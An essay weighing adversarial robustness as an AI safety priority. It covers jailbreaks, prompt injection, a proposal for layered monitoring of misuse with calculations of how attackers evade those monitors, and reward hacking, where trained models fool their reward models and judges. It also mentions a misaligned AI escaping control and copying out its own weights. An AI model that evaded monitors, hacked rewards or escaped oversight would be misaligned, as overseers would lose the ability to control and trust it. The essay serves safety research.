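# Adversarial robustness as a priority for AI safety funding and talent

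## Worst-case robustness and how research priorities are judged

Adversarial robustness is the ability of an AI system to behave acceptably on inputs chosen to make it fail. The research developed around image recognition in the early 2010s and now covers chatbots, content filters and software agents that read email and browse the web. Despite thousands of papers, attackers still succeed, and even Go programs that outplay the best humans lose to opponents who look for their weaknesses. AI safety funders and researchers choosing what to work on disagree about whether to respond by putting more effort into robustness or by spending it elsewhere. They disagree partly about machine learning and partly about how to compare research problems.

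### Average-case and worst-case performance

Developers usually judge a model by its average-case performance, meaning how well it does on inputs drawn at random from normal use. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, start from the standard way of writing this down, as an expected loss:

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\big[L(\theta,x,y)\big]$$

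Here $x$ is an input, say the pixel values of a photograph, and $y$ is the correct label for it. $\mathcal{D}$ is the distribution that such pairs come from. The symbol $\theta$ stands for the model's parameters, or weights, the numbers that training adjusts. $L$ is the loss, a score that rises as the model's answer gets worse, and $\mathbb{E}$ means the average over many draws. Worst-case performance, which is what adversarial robustness measures, adds an attacker:

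$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\Big[\max_{\delta\in\mathcal{S}} L(\theta,x+\delta,y)\Big]$$

The attacker sees each input and adds the change $\delta$ that makes the loss as high as possible, chosen from a set $\mathcal{S}$ of allowed changes. For images, researchers often let $\mathcal{S}$ contain every change that shifts each pixel by no more than some small amount.

A classifier can have a low average-case loss and still have a very high worst-case loss. Suppose one sorts photographs of cats and dogs, each with 10,000 pixels whose brightness runs from 0 to 1. It multiplies each pixel by either +1 or −1, adds the results, and answers "cat" if the total is above zero and "dog" if it is below. On 1,000 random photographs it gets 990 right, and in those 990 the total is between 5 and 60 points on the correct side of zero. If an error counts as a loss of 1 and a correct answer as 0, its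 average-case loss is 0.01. Now allow each pixel to change by 0.01, too little for anyone to notice. Random increases and decreases mostly cancel, so the total moves by about 1 point and accuracy stays at 99%. An attacker who knows the signs can change every pixel in the harmful direction, which moves the total by 10,000 × 0.01 = 100 points. This flips all 990 correct answers, and the other ten were already wrong, so accuracy falls to 0% and the worst-case loss is 1.

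Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) coined the term "adversarial example", for an input deliberately constructed to make a model fail, in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. Their experiments included two small networks for reading handwritten digits, each with a test error under 2%. Chosen changes averaging about 0.06 per pixel reduced both networks to 0% accuracy, while larger random noise of 0.1 per pixel caused no errors. Many of the altered images also fooled other networks, including some trained on entirely different examples, so a quirk of one training run is unlikely to explain the failures. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) argued in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* that networks fail this way because they behave too linearly, so many tiny changes add up. The problem was not limited to those early designs, as the title of *Most Convolutional Networks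 Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) indicates.

The obvious remedy is adversarial training, which means finding inputs on which the model fails and training it to handle them. In the version Mądry and colleagues tested, the training program first holds the weights fixed and searches for a harmful $\delta$. It computes the gradient, which measures how the loss responds to each pixel, changes the image slightly to raise the loss, moves the image back inside $\mathcal{S}$ if it has left, and repeats. Then it holds the altered images fixed and adjusts the weights to lower the loss on them. An ordinary digit classifier's accuracy fell from 99.2% to 6.4% under a simple one-step attack. The adversarially trained classifier was still 89.3% accurate under the strongest attack in their tests.

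The damage an attacker can do depends heavily on access to the model. An attacker who has the weights (the "white-box" case) can compute gradients directly. An attacker without them (the "black-box" case) can query the model and observe its answers, or build attacks on a similar model that may also work on the target. In the same experiments, an adversarially trained network for small colour photographs kept 45.8% accuracy against a white-box attack and 64.2% against attacks built on an independently trained copy. An open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download and modify, permanently gives every attacker white-box access. A company that serves its model over the internet can withhold the weights, limit queries and close accounts.

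The choice of $\mathcal{S}$ also deserves suspicion, because a model that does well on the second formula is robust to the changes someone thought to include but may fail against others. In *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety*, Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues (2021) criticized the field for concentrating on tiny changes to images when real attackers have no reason to limit themselves to such changes. For example, a malware author only needs to get a malicious file past the detector, and the file doesn't have to resemble a harmless one.

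### Language models, misuse and misalignment

Attackers of chatbots are mostly not limited to tiny changes, because they can type anything. A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to give help its developer meant it to refuse. A universal jailbreak is a reusable one that works on most harmful requests in a domain, such as questions about making biological weapons. In prompt injection, the attacker puts instructions in material the model reads on someone else's behalf. For example, a web page might contain hidden text telling an email assistant to forward its user's messages to a stranger. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the attack taxonomy of the US standards agency NIST, classifies the two kinds of attack separately, as direct prompting attacks and indirect prompt injection.

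The gap between average and worst case is, if anything, easier to see with language models than with images. A model might wrongly help with a dangerous request for only one phrasing in a million. Ordinary users would never notice, and the model would probably get a perfect score on a test of random phrasings. But an attacker who found that phrasing through an automated search, or copied it from a forum, would get help every time.

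Whether that matters for safety depends on the danger in question, and the usual division is between misuse and misalignment. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind paper, separates the two by who has the bad intent. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI with roughly human breadth of ability or more.) In misuse, the adversary is a user who instructs the system to cause harm against the developer's wishes, for instance by having it help attack a power grid. In misalignment, the adversary is the AI itself, which knowingly does harm its developer did not intend, with no attacker needed. The paper treats the categories as overlapping, since a misaligned system might recruit a criminal to help it copy its own weights out of the company.

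Robustness is fairly directly connected to misuse. Developers protect a deployed model chiefly by training it to refuse, filtering its inputs and outputs, monitoring use and banning accounts. A jailbreak is an attempt to get past some of these safeguards. The connection to misalignment is harder to argue, because it is less clear who would choose the worst input. One candidate is the AI system being trained. Developers often train a model on scores from a second model, called a reward model, and a system that searches hard for high scores may find answers that the reward model overrates.

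Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025) argue in *Misalignment or misuse?* that many current alignment techniques plausibly raise the risk of catastrophic misuse, because a system that reliably does what people want will also do it for people with terrible aims. They think robustness could ease this tension between preventing misalignment and preventing misuse, as could methods for controlling AI systems and, especially, good governance. A funder who worries only about misalignment might therefore still have an indirect reason to care about jailbreaks.

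### Importance, neglectedness and tractability

Work on a real weakness with serious consequences is not always worth funding. Much of the money and career advice in AI safety comes from effective altruism, a movement that tries to do as much good as possible with limited resources. Its standard framework for comparing problems scores them on importance, neglectedness and tractability. According to the EA Forum's *ITN framework*, Holden Karnofsky developed it around 2013 at the project that later became the funder Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving. Coefficient Giving's *Cause Selection* lists the same three criteria: how much good a breakthrough would do, how little attention others give the cause, and whether a funder has clear ways to contribute to progress.

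Owen Cotton-Barratt turned the criteria into an equation in 2014, and the career-advice organisation 80,000 Hours adopted it. The definitions in 80,000 Hours' *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact* multiply out to the quantity a donor wants to know:

$$\frac{\text{good done}}{\text{extra dollar}}=\underbrace{\frac{\text{good done}}{\text{\% of problem solved}}}_{\text{importance}}\times\underbrace{\frac{\text{\% of problem solved}}{\text{\% more resources}}}_{\text{tractability}}\times\underbrace{\frac{\text{\% more resources}}{\text{extra dollar}}}_{\text{neglectedness}}$$

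The same equation works for an extra researcher in place of the extra dollar. Suppose that fully solving a problem would do 1,000 units of good, and that doubling the effort would solve 5% of it. If the world spends $20 million a year on the problem, another $1 million is a 5% increase, which solves about 0.25% of the problem and does 2.5 units of good. If the world already spends $2 billion, the same $1 million is a 0.05% increase and does 0.025 units, a hundredth as much, even though the problem is equally important. This reasoning is based on the assumption that returns diminish because people tend to take the best opportunities first. 80,000 Hours gives the example of mass childhood immunisation, which is extremely effective, but governments and large foundations already pay for it, so a new donor may do more good elsewhere.

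Dan Hendrycks, the lead author of *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety*, later co-wrote a post that rated a list of AI safety problems from one to three dots each for importance, tractability and neglectedness. Adversarial robustness got three dots for importance, two for tractability and one for neglectedness. Training AI systems not to seek power got the same marks for importance and tractability but three for neglectedness, because only a handful of people were working on it. On this scoring, the only reason to prefer it to adversarial robustness is that fewer people already work on it. Hendrycks qualified the single dot, however, noting that academics rarely studied robustness in larger systems, for lack of computing power, and had barely explored attackers with big budgets and unfamiliar methods.

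That qualification exposes a weakness in the framework, whose answer depends on how broadly one defines the problem. "Adversarial robustness" could mean resistance to tiny changes in images, the security of machine learning in general, or safeguards on the most capable language models that withstand determined experts. The essay *ITN 201 pitfalls in ITN BOTECs* (BOTECs are back-of-the-envelope calculations) warns against using a broad definition to judge a problem's importance and a narrow one to count the people working on it, which makes almost any problem look like a good use of resources. An advocate makes this mistake by crediting robustness research with preventing AI-assisted catastrophes in general, then counting only the few groups attacking frontier models. A sceptic can make the opposite mistake by counting every paper on image classifiers as effort toward stopping jailbreaks.

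The essay also points out that there may be a limit to what a line of work can achieve. Even a perfect defence against jailbreaks would not stop someone who steals a model's weights from retraining it to comply with harmful requests. The importance term should therefore cover only the harm from misuse that better robustness could prevent.

Importance, tractability and neglectedness are also not independent. A problem may be tractable because nobody has tried the easy ideas, and still important because nobody has solved it. Someone who rates it highly on all three factors for that reason has counted its neglect three times. The equation avoids this if its definitions are followed, particularly if tractability is defined as progress per percentage increase in effort. In conversation, people more often mean progress per dollar, which already includes neglectedness.

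The equation is most useful when each increase in effort produces a bit more progress and a bit more good, but security defences may not work that way. Closing nine of ten routes past a safeguard could be worth very little if attackers share the tenth. It could also be worth a lot if finding the tenth takes months of expert labour, which is beyond most attackers. Which of these is closer to the truth matters more to the value of robustness research than any score in dots.

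The case for putting more money and people into adversarial robustness then comes down to five premises:

1. Robustness matters for misuse. Better resistance to attack would prevent serious harm that the other safeguards would let through.
2. Robustness matters for misalignment. AI systems that pursue unintended aims would be less likely to arise, or easier to catch, if reward models and monitors held up on worst-case inputs. Either this or the misuse premise could make the problem important without the other.
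3. Robustness is neglected. The relevant work, under the same definition that made the problem look important, has few enough people and dollars that an addition would count.
4. Robustness is tractable. More effort would make attacks appreciably harder, at a cost in usefulness that developers would accept.
5. Robustness will not arrive without dedicated work. If larger models or ordinary commercial pressure would bring it anyway, extra funding buys at most an earlier date. 80,000 Hours admits to having no general method for handling effort that other people will put in later, so this premise needs an argument of its own.

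## The case from misuse, and the reply that other safeguards suffice

AI safety researchers had already discussed robustness as an aid to supervising AI systems. In *Adversarial Robustness Could Help Prevent Catastrophic Misuse* (2023), Aidan O'Gara argued that it could also stop people from using AI to cause a catastrophe. Ryan Greenblatt soon replied that a company could plausibly keep that risk under control even if its models stayed as easy to jailbreak as they were then. Both thought more robust models would help, but they disagreed about how much harm would get past the other safeguards if models did not become more robust.

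### O'Gara's argument

O'Gara starts from the premise that misuse of AI could cause a catastrophe through cyberattacks, mass persuasion or, most plausibly in O'Gara's view, bioterrorism. An early sign came from a class at MIT, where undergraduates used a jailbreak to question chatbots about pandemics and within an hour had the names of four potential pandemic pathogens and advice on obtaining them. O'Gara was worried about later models rather than those of 2023, which lacked key information and were perhaps no more useful to a terrorist than a textbook. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, had told the US Congress that models might be able to supply the missing steps within two or three years.

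Those years have now passed. The *Frontier AI Trends Report* from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) found that models outperform PhD-level experts at answering open-ended questions in chemistry and biology, writing protocols and troubleshooting laboratory work. But Greenblatt has doubts about whether a lack of knowledge is what stops would-be bioterrorists.

The second premise is that models do not reliably refuse to help. O'Gara cited an attack by Andy Zou and colleagues, who used an automated search to find text that made one model misbehave and then tried the same text on others. GPT-4 misbehaved on 46.9% of attempts and Claude 2 on only 2.1%. A different attack, which steered models into playing a persona, got harmful answers from Claude 2 61% of the time. The 61% matters more for judging Claude 2's safety, because attackers can choose their method.

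O'Gara also expected the weakness to last, because few published defences had survived a determined attack. Redwood Research, the AI safety group where Greenblatt works, had tried and failed to build a system that never produced text describing injuries.

Progress still seemed possible, because researchers had paid much less attention to language models than to images, and a company that hosts a model can watch for suspicious users and respond to new attacks. Even a defence that stops only some attackers is useful, since most people can't invent their own jailbreaks. O'Gara concluded that the problem deserved more researchers and more donor funding.

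That conclusion also depends on whether something cheaper could prevent the same harm. O'Gara acknowledged other measures, such as removing hazardous information from training data and making companies legally liable, and wanted robustness to be one layer of defence among several. The argument does not show how much protection robustness would add to the other layers.

### Greenblatt's alternative

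Greenblatt (2024), in *Managing catastrophic misuse without robust AIs*, considers a company that serves a powerful model through an API, the interface through which customers send it queries. The proposal depends on the assumption that the attackers would be a small group without top experts who want to build a biological weapon but keep getting stuck, and so need the equivalent of many hours of expert advice. Getting that advice would take at least hundreds of queries, possibly thousands, and each one gives the company a chance to notice the attack.

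The company removes biology data, especially on virology and synthetic biology, from the training data of its main model, then checks that the model is weak in the subject. If biologists need help, the company trains a second version on the excluded data and offers it separately, at perhaps five times the price, to customers who have submitted a passport or something similar. This version refuses dangerous requests only about as reliably as GPT-4 or Claude 2 did.

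A monitor made up of several AI models then checks the queries and answers. Experts read the most suspicious ones, perhaps 1% of the total. If they find an attempt at bioterrorism, the company permanently bans the customer and refers the case to the FBI. An attempted jailbreak is also enough for a ban.

The monitoring models are deliberately different. One might receive only the question, another only the answer, and a third a paraphrase or a copy with random parts missing. An attacker has to fool all of them without knowing exactly how they work, and can't practise on them because a failed attempt may end in a ban. Withholding information from the models makes them harder to fool, but it also makes ordinary monitoring harder.

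Greenblatt therefore objects to relying on the robustness of individual models. The safeguards as a whole must still withstand people trying to beat them, and in that sense Greenblatt's proposal is also a proposal for adversarial robustness. Research on making monitors hard to fool would contribute to both O'Gara's programme and Greenblatt's.

### How weak a monitor can be

Redwood Research's version of the post includes a calculation that makes the plan look surprisingly undemanding. Suppose that an attack takes 100 queries and that the monitor flags each of them with probability 5%, while also flagging 0.1% of harmless queries. Suppose too that reviewers recognise any dangerous query they see. The attacker succeeds only if the monitor misses all 100:

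$$P(\text{caught}) = 1 - 0.95^{100} \approx 1 - 0.006 = 99.4\%$$

A monitor that misses 19 dangerous queries out of 20 would thus stop all but about one attacker in 170.

The chance of detection falls to 79% if the attacker needs only 30 queries, and to 40% if 10 are enough. Greenblatt thinks that between 1 and 30 very good answers probably wouldn't help much with bioterrorism, but calls this a possible crux. A commenter on the post accepted layered defences for the near term but worried about models that surpass human experts in fields relevant to weapons, such as finding toxic substances. One answer from such a model might be more useful than many hours of human advice, and the company would then have few chances to detect the misuse.

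The risk also grows with the number of attackers. With 200 of them, the chance that at least one gets through is about 70%. Greenblatt proposes shutting the service down or making the monitoring much more reliable once more than three FBI investigations are open. If attackers came one at a time and no investigation closed, the chance that one succeeded before the company caught four would be about 2%. But reviewers have to be quick, because an attacker who sends all 100 queries in an afternoon may finish before anyone reads the first flagged one. Greenblatt therefore suggests pausing accounts with many queries awaiting review.

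A more serious problem is that the calculation treats each query as a separate roll of the dice. Jailbreaks often don't work like that. If a trick of phrasing hides one question about virology from the monitor, it will probably hide the next one too. Suppose that with probability $q$ an attacker has a single method that always evades the monitor, and otherwise faces the same 5% risk on each query. Then

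$$P(\text{caught}) = (1-q)\,(1-0.95^{100})$$

| Chance that the attacker has such a method ($q$) | Chance of detection | Successful attackers per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 99.4% | 6 |
| 1% | 98.4% | 16 |
| 5% | 94.4% | 56 |
| 10% | 89.5% | 105 |
| 20% | 79.5% | 205 |

Even a 1% chance of such a method nearly triples the number of successful attackers. Detection can never exceed $1-q$, so neither longer attacks nor a monitor that is better only against ordinary attackers can bring the detection rate back up. At $q = 10\%$, raising the catch rate on ordinary attackers' queries from 5% to 50% improves overall detection only from 89.5% to 90%. To do much better, the company has to reduce $q$ by improving the monitor's worst-case performance.

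The company can't tell from an average catch rate which situation it is in. Its monitor might flag 5% of all attackers' queries. If every attacker faces the same independent 5% risk on each query, the company catches 99.4% of them. But if 95% of attackers have a method that always works and the monitor flags every query from the rest, the average is the same and the company catches only 5% of attackers.

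Greenblatt recognises that the plan fails if someone can consistently fool both the model and all its monitors. The varied monitors and the bans are meant to make this unlikely. Greenblatt would also have several red teams, groups hired to attack the system, each try about 50 different bioterrorism queries, and would accept the safeguards only if the teams were very likely to get caught. The test is sensible, but a handful of teams could all miss a method that is hard to find. If each had a 10% chance of finding such a method, five independent teams would all miss it 59% of the time, and it would take 29 teams for a 95% chance that at least one finds it. Teams that include biologists and language-model experts should do better than a typical attacker, so the test is more informative than those figures suggest.

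The value of $q$ can also change overnight if someone posts a working jailbreak on a forum. Greenblatt suggests software that reads such forums, tries new jailbreaks and produces training data to teach the monitors to spot them. That would help with published methods, but not with those an attacker keeps secret.

### What it costs to have people read queries

In the discussion under the 2023 post, O'Gara pointed out that Greenblatt's plan still uses automated monitoring, so it would cost more or work less well if attackers could fool the monitors. The only way to avoid this dependence entirely would be to have people read everything. O'Gara estimated what that would cost for a chatbot subscription priced at $20 a month. If a subscriber sends 10 queries a day and a reviewer needs 15 seconds for each, the reviewing takes 1.25 hours a month. That costs $6.25 at a wage of $5 an hour and $18.75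 at $15 an hour, which is nearly the full subscription price. At a cent per query, reading the roughly three trillion Google searches made each year would cost $30 billion, or about two-thirds of O'Gara's estimate of the profit from search.

Greenblatt had not proposed that people read every query, which these figures show they can't do. Under the same assumptions, reading 0.1% of queries would take reviewers 4.5 seconds per subscriber each month and cost less than two cents, even at $15 an hour. O'Gara objected that attacks often beat detectors 50% or even 100% of the time, so using detectors to choose what people read would save money only by missing attacks. Greenblatt replied that those attackers had probably been able to practise against the detectors, and that a 5% catch rate would be enough.

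O'Gara then accepted that Claude 2 could probably reach that rate, but worried that models that process images would be harder to defend, with attacks regularly getting past the monitors more than 95% of the time. A 95% success rate for the attacker is the same as Greenblatt's 5% catch rate, so it wouldn't make the plan fail on its own. If 99% of attacks got past the monitors, the chance of catching at least one in 100 queries would fall to 63%. Greenblatt also noted that some monitors could ignore the images and check only the model's text output.

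But fifteen seconds is probably too little time to judge a technical question about biology. Suppose that a million subscribers to the biology service each send 300 queries a month. Reviewers would have to read about 300,000 of these. At five minutes each and $100 an hour, this would cost $2.5 million a month, or $2.50 per subscriber, which a company could charge for. But if ten attackers send 100 queries each, the monitor flags only about 50 of them, so only one in every 6,000 queries that reviewers read comes from an attacker. The 99.4% figure assumes that a reviewer recognises an attacker's first flagged query. A well-disguised question could get past the expert as well as the software, and better classifiers would only partly solve this.

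### Whether misuse deserves the effort

Greenblatt also thinks that most researchers could do more good by working to prevent misaligned AI systems from taking over than by working to prevent misuse through an API. Large-scale cybercrime or persuasion would take so many queries that society would probably notice before the damage was comparable to ten million deaths, and governments could then restrict access to powerful models. Bioterrorism might come with less warning, but Greenblatt suspects that the laboratory work and a shortage of competent people who want to kill on such a scale would still be obstacles. Greenblatt concedes that many people who know more about bioterrorism see a large risk.

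O'Gara answered that if catastrophes are that hard to cause, people should worry less about rogue AI systems too. Greenblatt agreed only in part, because a human terrorist has to know what to ask and how to ask it without alerting the monitors. An AI system that had escaped its developer's control could supply the skill itself, spend months on the project and perhaps hide from attempts to shut it down.

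This is a fair reason to rank misalignment above misuse, but it doesn't show that work on misuse is a waste. O'Gara argued only that robustness belonged in the field, at no more than 5 or 10% of current safety research, not that it was the best choice for any particular researcher. O'Gara also expected the field to grow to thousands of people, who could not all usefully work on its few most popular topics. A funder with one grant to make could reasonably side with Greenblatt, while one planning for a much larger field might side with O'Gara.

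### Safeguards as the basis of safety claims

O'Gara and Greenblatt were arguing about defences that, as far as O'Gara knew, no one had publicly built or tested. At the time, companies mostly justified releasing a model by arguing that it had no dangerous capabilities, in which case a jailbreak couldn't do much damage. In 2025 Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI began to say that their most powerful models might be able to help people make biological weapons, so their claim that these models were safe to release now depended on safeguards.

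The change is also visible in written policy. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compares the policies of twelve developers and finds that all of them include measures against misuse of deployed models. Under OpenAI's policy, a model with "High" capability in a dangerous field must have robust safeguards before release. In biology, a model reaches that level if it can meaningfully help novices create a known threat. A weakness in a safeguard therefore now also weakens the company's argument for releasing the model, which makes the misuse premise stronger than it was in 2023.

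It is harder to tell whether the other layers work as Greenblatt expected. *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse*, a technical report from the research organisation GovAI, warns that there is no agreed way to judge whether safeguards are effective. Current evaluations mostly test the safeguards on the model and have gaps in their coverage of access controls and monitoring after release, and Greenblatt's plan relies heavily on both. A developer may also offer the same model with different safeguards on different platforms. A determined attacker will look for the version with the weakest safeguards, so a single score for the model could be misleading.

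Attackers have found ways around some of these layers. In November 2026 the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported in *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster* (2026) that attacks using AI agents had risen markedly since September. Johnson (2026) reported in *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* that the attackers combined ready-made hacking software with what the agency called "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers".

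Resold access is a particular problem for a plan that relies on bans. Greenblatt assumes that catching an attacker once is enough, because the company knows who the customer is. But someone who buys accounts from a reseller can open another after each ban. At a 5% catch rate, that person would lose about five accounts over 100 queries, which may be only a minor expense. The model's refusals and filters still apply to anyone who uses the account, so resellers make robustness more valuable relative to identity checks and bans.

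The NCSC report also gives some support to spending money outside AI companies. According to *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026), the agency said that the attackers exploited no new weaknesses, that their activity was easy to detect for now, and that good security practice would prevent nearly everything it had seen. Against these attacks, fixing vulnerable computers would help more than making chatbots refuse, and it would work whichever model the attacker used.

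Greenblatt's estimates for cybercrime now look more dated than those for biology. Greenblatt reasoned that language models would mainly make hackers' labour cheaper, so a company might keep the damage below $100 million by allowing no more than 100,000 criminal queries, which implies an average of $1,000 of damage per query. But an instruction to an AI agent can now start a long task. Johnson describes an attack on a healthcare organisation in Argentina in which the attacker gave only rudimentary instructions, and after 90 minutes the agent had found and exploited a vulnerability. A company that counted only the attacker's messages would badly underestimate how much it had helped.

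### What robustness can't do for open-weight models

Neither side of the 2023 exchange thought its proposals would help much once dangerous weights were public. O'Gara assumed that closed models would be more dangerous than open ones and that attackers could query them. Greenblatt said that none of the measures in the plan would work on open models, and that developers should avoid releasing the weights of an AI that made bioweapons substantially easier to build, at least until strong defences existed.

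An attacker who has a model's weights escapes the developer's monitoring, filters and bans, and the developer can't recall the copies if someone discovers a new weakness. The attacker can often retrain the model quite easily to stop refusing, and may not even need to. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026) reports that safeguards hardly got in the testers' way. One model, DeepSeek V4-Pro, occasionally refused a task, and the testers asked again until it complied.

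Removing dangerous material from the training data should last longer than training a model to refuse, because an attacker would have to put the missing knowledge back. But it isn't a complete solution either, because Greenblatt's plan has the company create its biology model by training on the excluded data, and an attacker with the same data and enough computing power could in principle do the same.

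The value of robustness on hosted models therefore depends on how far open models lag behind them. AISI compared the two on 70 short cybersecurity tasks and on longer simulated attacks. On the short tasks, GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model from June 2026, performed about as well as Anthropic's Opus 4.6, released four months earlier. On a simulated company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours to break into, it got about as far as Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older. Through most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. AISI considers the network result weaker evidence because it had fewer tests of that kind. It also cautions that open models may take longer to match the large jumps that closed models made in April 2026.

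More recent comparisons of general ability give similar results, with some disagreement. On 3 December, *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) put Kimi K3.1 Pro 93 days behind the proprietary frontier and Amazon Ergo 177 days behind. A month earlier, *Mô hình AI mở của Trung Quốc có thể kém hơn ước tính* (VnExpress, 2026) had reported new tests suggesting that Chinese open models were weaker than estimated. None of these comparisons measures help with biological weapons, where the gap could be larger or smaller.

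A lag of several months makes robustness less valuable, but not worthless. Suppose a hosted model becomes able to give some dangerous kind of help in January and an open model can do the same in June. Perfect safeguards on the hosted model would delay that help by five months. The delay could prevent a lot of harm if software companies use it to fix the vulnerabilities that the model can find, but if nobody prepares, the same attacks may happen five months later. The frontier also keeps moving, so hosted models may always be able to do some dangerous things that open ones can't, and robustness helps keep people from misusing those abilities.

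Open models also weaken the deterrent that Greenblatt's plan relies on. Saxe argues in *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency* that attackers had held back from using hosted models partly because the companies kept logs that could later expose the attackers' methods and targets. A capable open model leaves no such record with a company. It can also be very cheap. AISI estimates that, at the developers' advertised prices, one long simulated attack costs roughly $85 with Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro.

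Yet some attackers buy resold access to hosted models. This suggests that hosted models offer them something that free open models don't, although some buyers may just find resold access easier than renting the hardware to run a large open model.

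## Whether robustness also matters for misalignment

O'Gara and Greenblatt were arguing about people who misuse AI. If robustness helped only against such people, a funder worried mainly about misalignment could leave it to companies and security researchers. Coefficient Giving, for example, prefers funding safety over security. FAR.AI, a safety research nonprofit, argued in *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023) that alignment depends on robustness too. It was most concerned about the models that developers use to train or check other models, where the training process itself can act as the attacker.

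### Models that train and check other models

Most plans for aligning an advanced AI system rely on helper models. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), for example, people compare pairs of answers, and a helper called the reward model learns to predict which they would prefer. Training then pushes the main system toward answers that the reward model scores highly, including any it overrates. Researchers call exploiting these mistakes reward hacking, and it can leave the main system misaligned even without a human attacker.

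The argument depends on helpers having such flaws. FAR.AI knew of no machine learning system for a non-trivial task that had withstood a well-resourced attack, and put the chance that researchers would solve robustness before AI transforms the world at 20%. The main system may not need to be more capable than its helper to exploit these flaws. FAR.AI's researchers used less than 14% of the computing power used to train the Go program KataGo to train a program that beat a superhuman version of it in 97% of games.

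FAR.AI then rated five kinds of alignment method by the main system's ability to exploit the helper and its incentive to do so. Incentive mostly means how directly training rewards a system for fooling the helper, although a system that understands its situation might also fool it deliberately. Training on a learned reward model got medium for ability, high for incentive and high for overall risk, because this training selects for a high score from the helper. FAR.AI gave the same three ratings to scalable oversight, a family of methods in which AI helps people judge work they couldn't judge alone, for instance by having two models debate.

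FAR.AI rated imitation learning, in which a model learns to copy recorded human behaviour, medium for ability but low for incentive, and so low-to-medium for risk. The incentive is low because fooling a helper does little to make a model match a fixed set of examples. But a model trained this way doesn't get much better than the people it copies. Iterated distillation and amplification is meant to get past that limit. A model answers hard questions by consulting copies of itself, and developers train a new model to imitate the result. The incentive is still low, because the model does best by avoiding questions that would mislead its copies. But a model is well placed to find its own weaknesses, so FAR.AI rated ability high and the overall risk medium.

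Auditing tools, such as software that looks inside a model for signs of deception, were rated low for ability, medium for incentive and low-to-medium for risk. The main system can't practise against a test that developers run only once, at the end of training. But if developers use the results to decide when to stop a training run or change its settings, they may gradually select a model that passes the test without being safe.

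FAR.AI calls these ratings subjective, but the reasoning behind them also explains why Greenblatt's plan for misuse doesn't apply to misalignment. That plan relied on bans, which penalize the attacker for each failed attempt. In training on a reward model, a failed attempt brings almost no penalty, and the scores show which attempts came closest.

The post that Hendrycks co-wrote makes a parallel argument about human values. One AI system might contain a learned proxy for what people value, and developers might task another with scoring as high as possible on it. The second system can score well by exploiting any weaknesses in the proxy, but if that becomes hard enough, the easiest way to score well is to do what people value. The post even suggests that a fully robust proxy should be safe to optimise, but this is true only if the proxy represents the right values.

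### What training does to one bad score

A reward model can be very accurate and still ruin the system it trains. Suppose a model is learning to answer maths questions. At first, 30% of its answers are good, 69.9% are poor, and 0.1% are odd, consisting only of a confident opening line. Poor and odd answers are equally worthless. The reward model correctly gives good answers a score of 1 and poor ones 0, but it gives odd ones 2. It is right about 99.9% of answers, so it would look excellent in a test on a random sample.

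Developers usually subtract a penalty for drifting away from the original model. The penalty is a number $\beta$ multiplied by the KL divergence, which measures how far the probabilities of different answers have moved. The best trade-off between score and penalty gives each kind of answer $y$ the probability

$$\pi(y)=\frac{\pi_0(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}}{Z}$$

where $\pi_0(y)$ is its original probability, $r(y)$ is its score, and $Z$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. A smaller $\beta$ allows training to chase the score harder.

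| Penalty ($\beta$) | Good answers | Poor answers | Odd answers | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 30% | 69.9% | 0.1% | 0.30 |
| 1 | 53.6% | 45.9% | 0.5% | 0.55 |
| 0.5 | 74.6% | 23.5% | 1.8% | 0.78 |
| 0.25 | 81.7% | 3.5% | 14.9% | 1.11 |
| 0.2 | 66.2% | 1.0% | 32.8% | 1.32 |
| 0.1 | 1.3% | 0.0% | 98.7% | 1.99 |

The average score rises all the way down the table, but the share of good answers peaks and then collapses. A developer who watched only the score would think training was still improving the model. Making the odd answers a thousand times rarer at the start wouldn't help much, because at $\beta=0.05$ they would still make up more than 99.9% of the output.

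However, a partial improvement in robustness can help a lot. If adversarial training lowered the reward model's score for odd answers from 2 to 1.2, they would still score higher than good ones. But at $\beta=0.1$, the share of good answers would rise from 1.3% to 97.6%.

Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) report almost exactly this failure in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*. They were training a model on questions with known answers, using a second language model to judge whether each response matched the reference answer. The responses shrank to fewer than 30 tokens (a token is a word or part of one) and became empty openers such as "Solution" or "Thought process:", which the judge kept marking correct. The researchers then tried ten such responses on other judges. "Thought process:" fooled two large open models roughly 60–90% of the time, and a single colon fooled GPT-4o up to 35% of the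 time.

They fixed most of this with a simple form of adversarial training. They took the first sentence of each of 20,000 model-written solutions, labelled these fragments as wrong, and added them to 160,000 ordinary training examples. The retrained judges almost never accepted the empty responses, including kinds that weren't in the new data, and the smaller judge still agreed closely with people about real answers. The larger one accepted a lone comma 5.1% of the time on one set of questions. But a trick that works so rarely usually earns less reward than trying to answer, so training is unlikely to reinforce it unless the questions are very hard.

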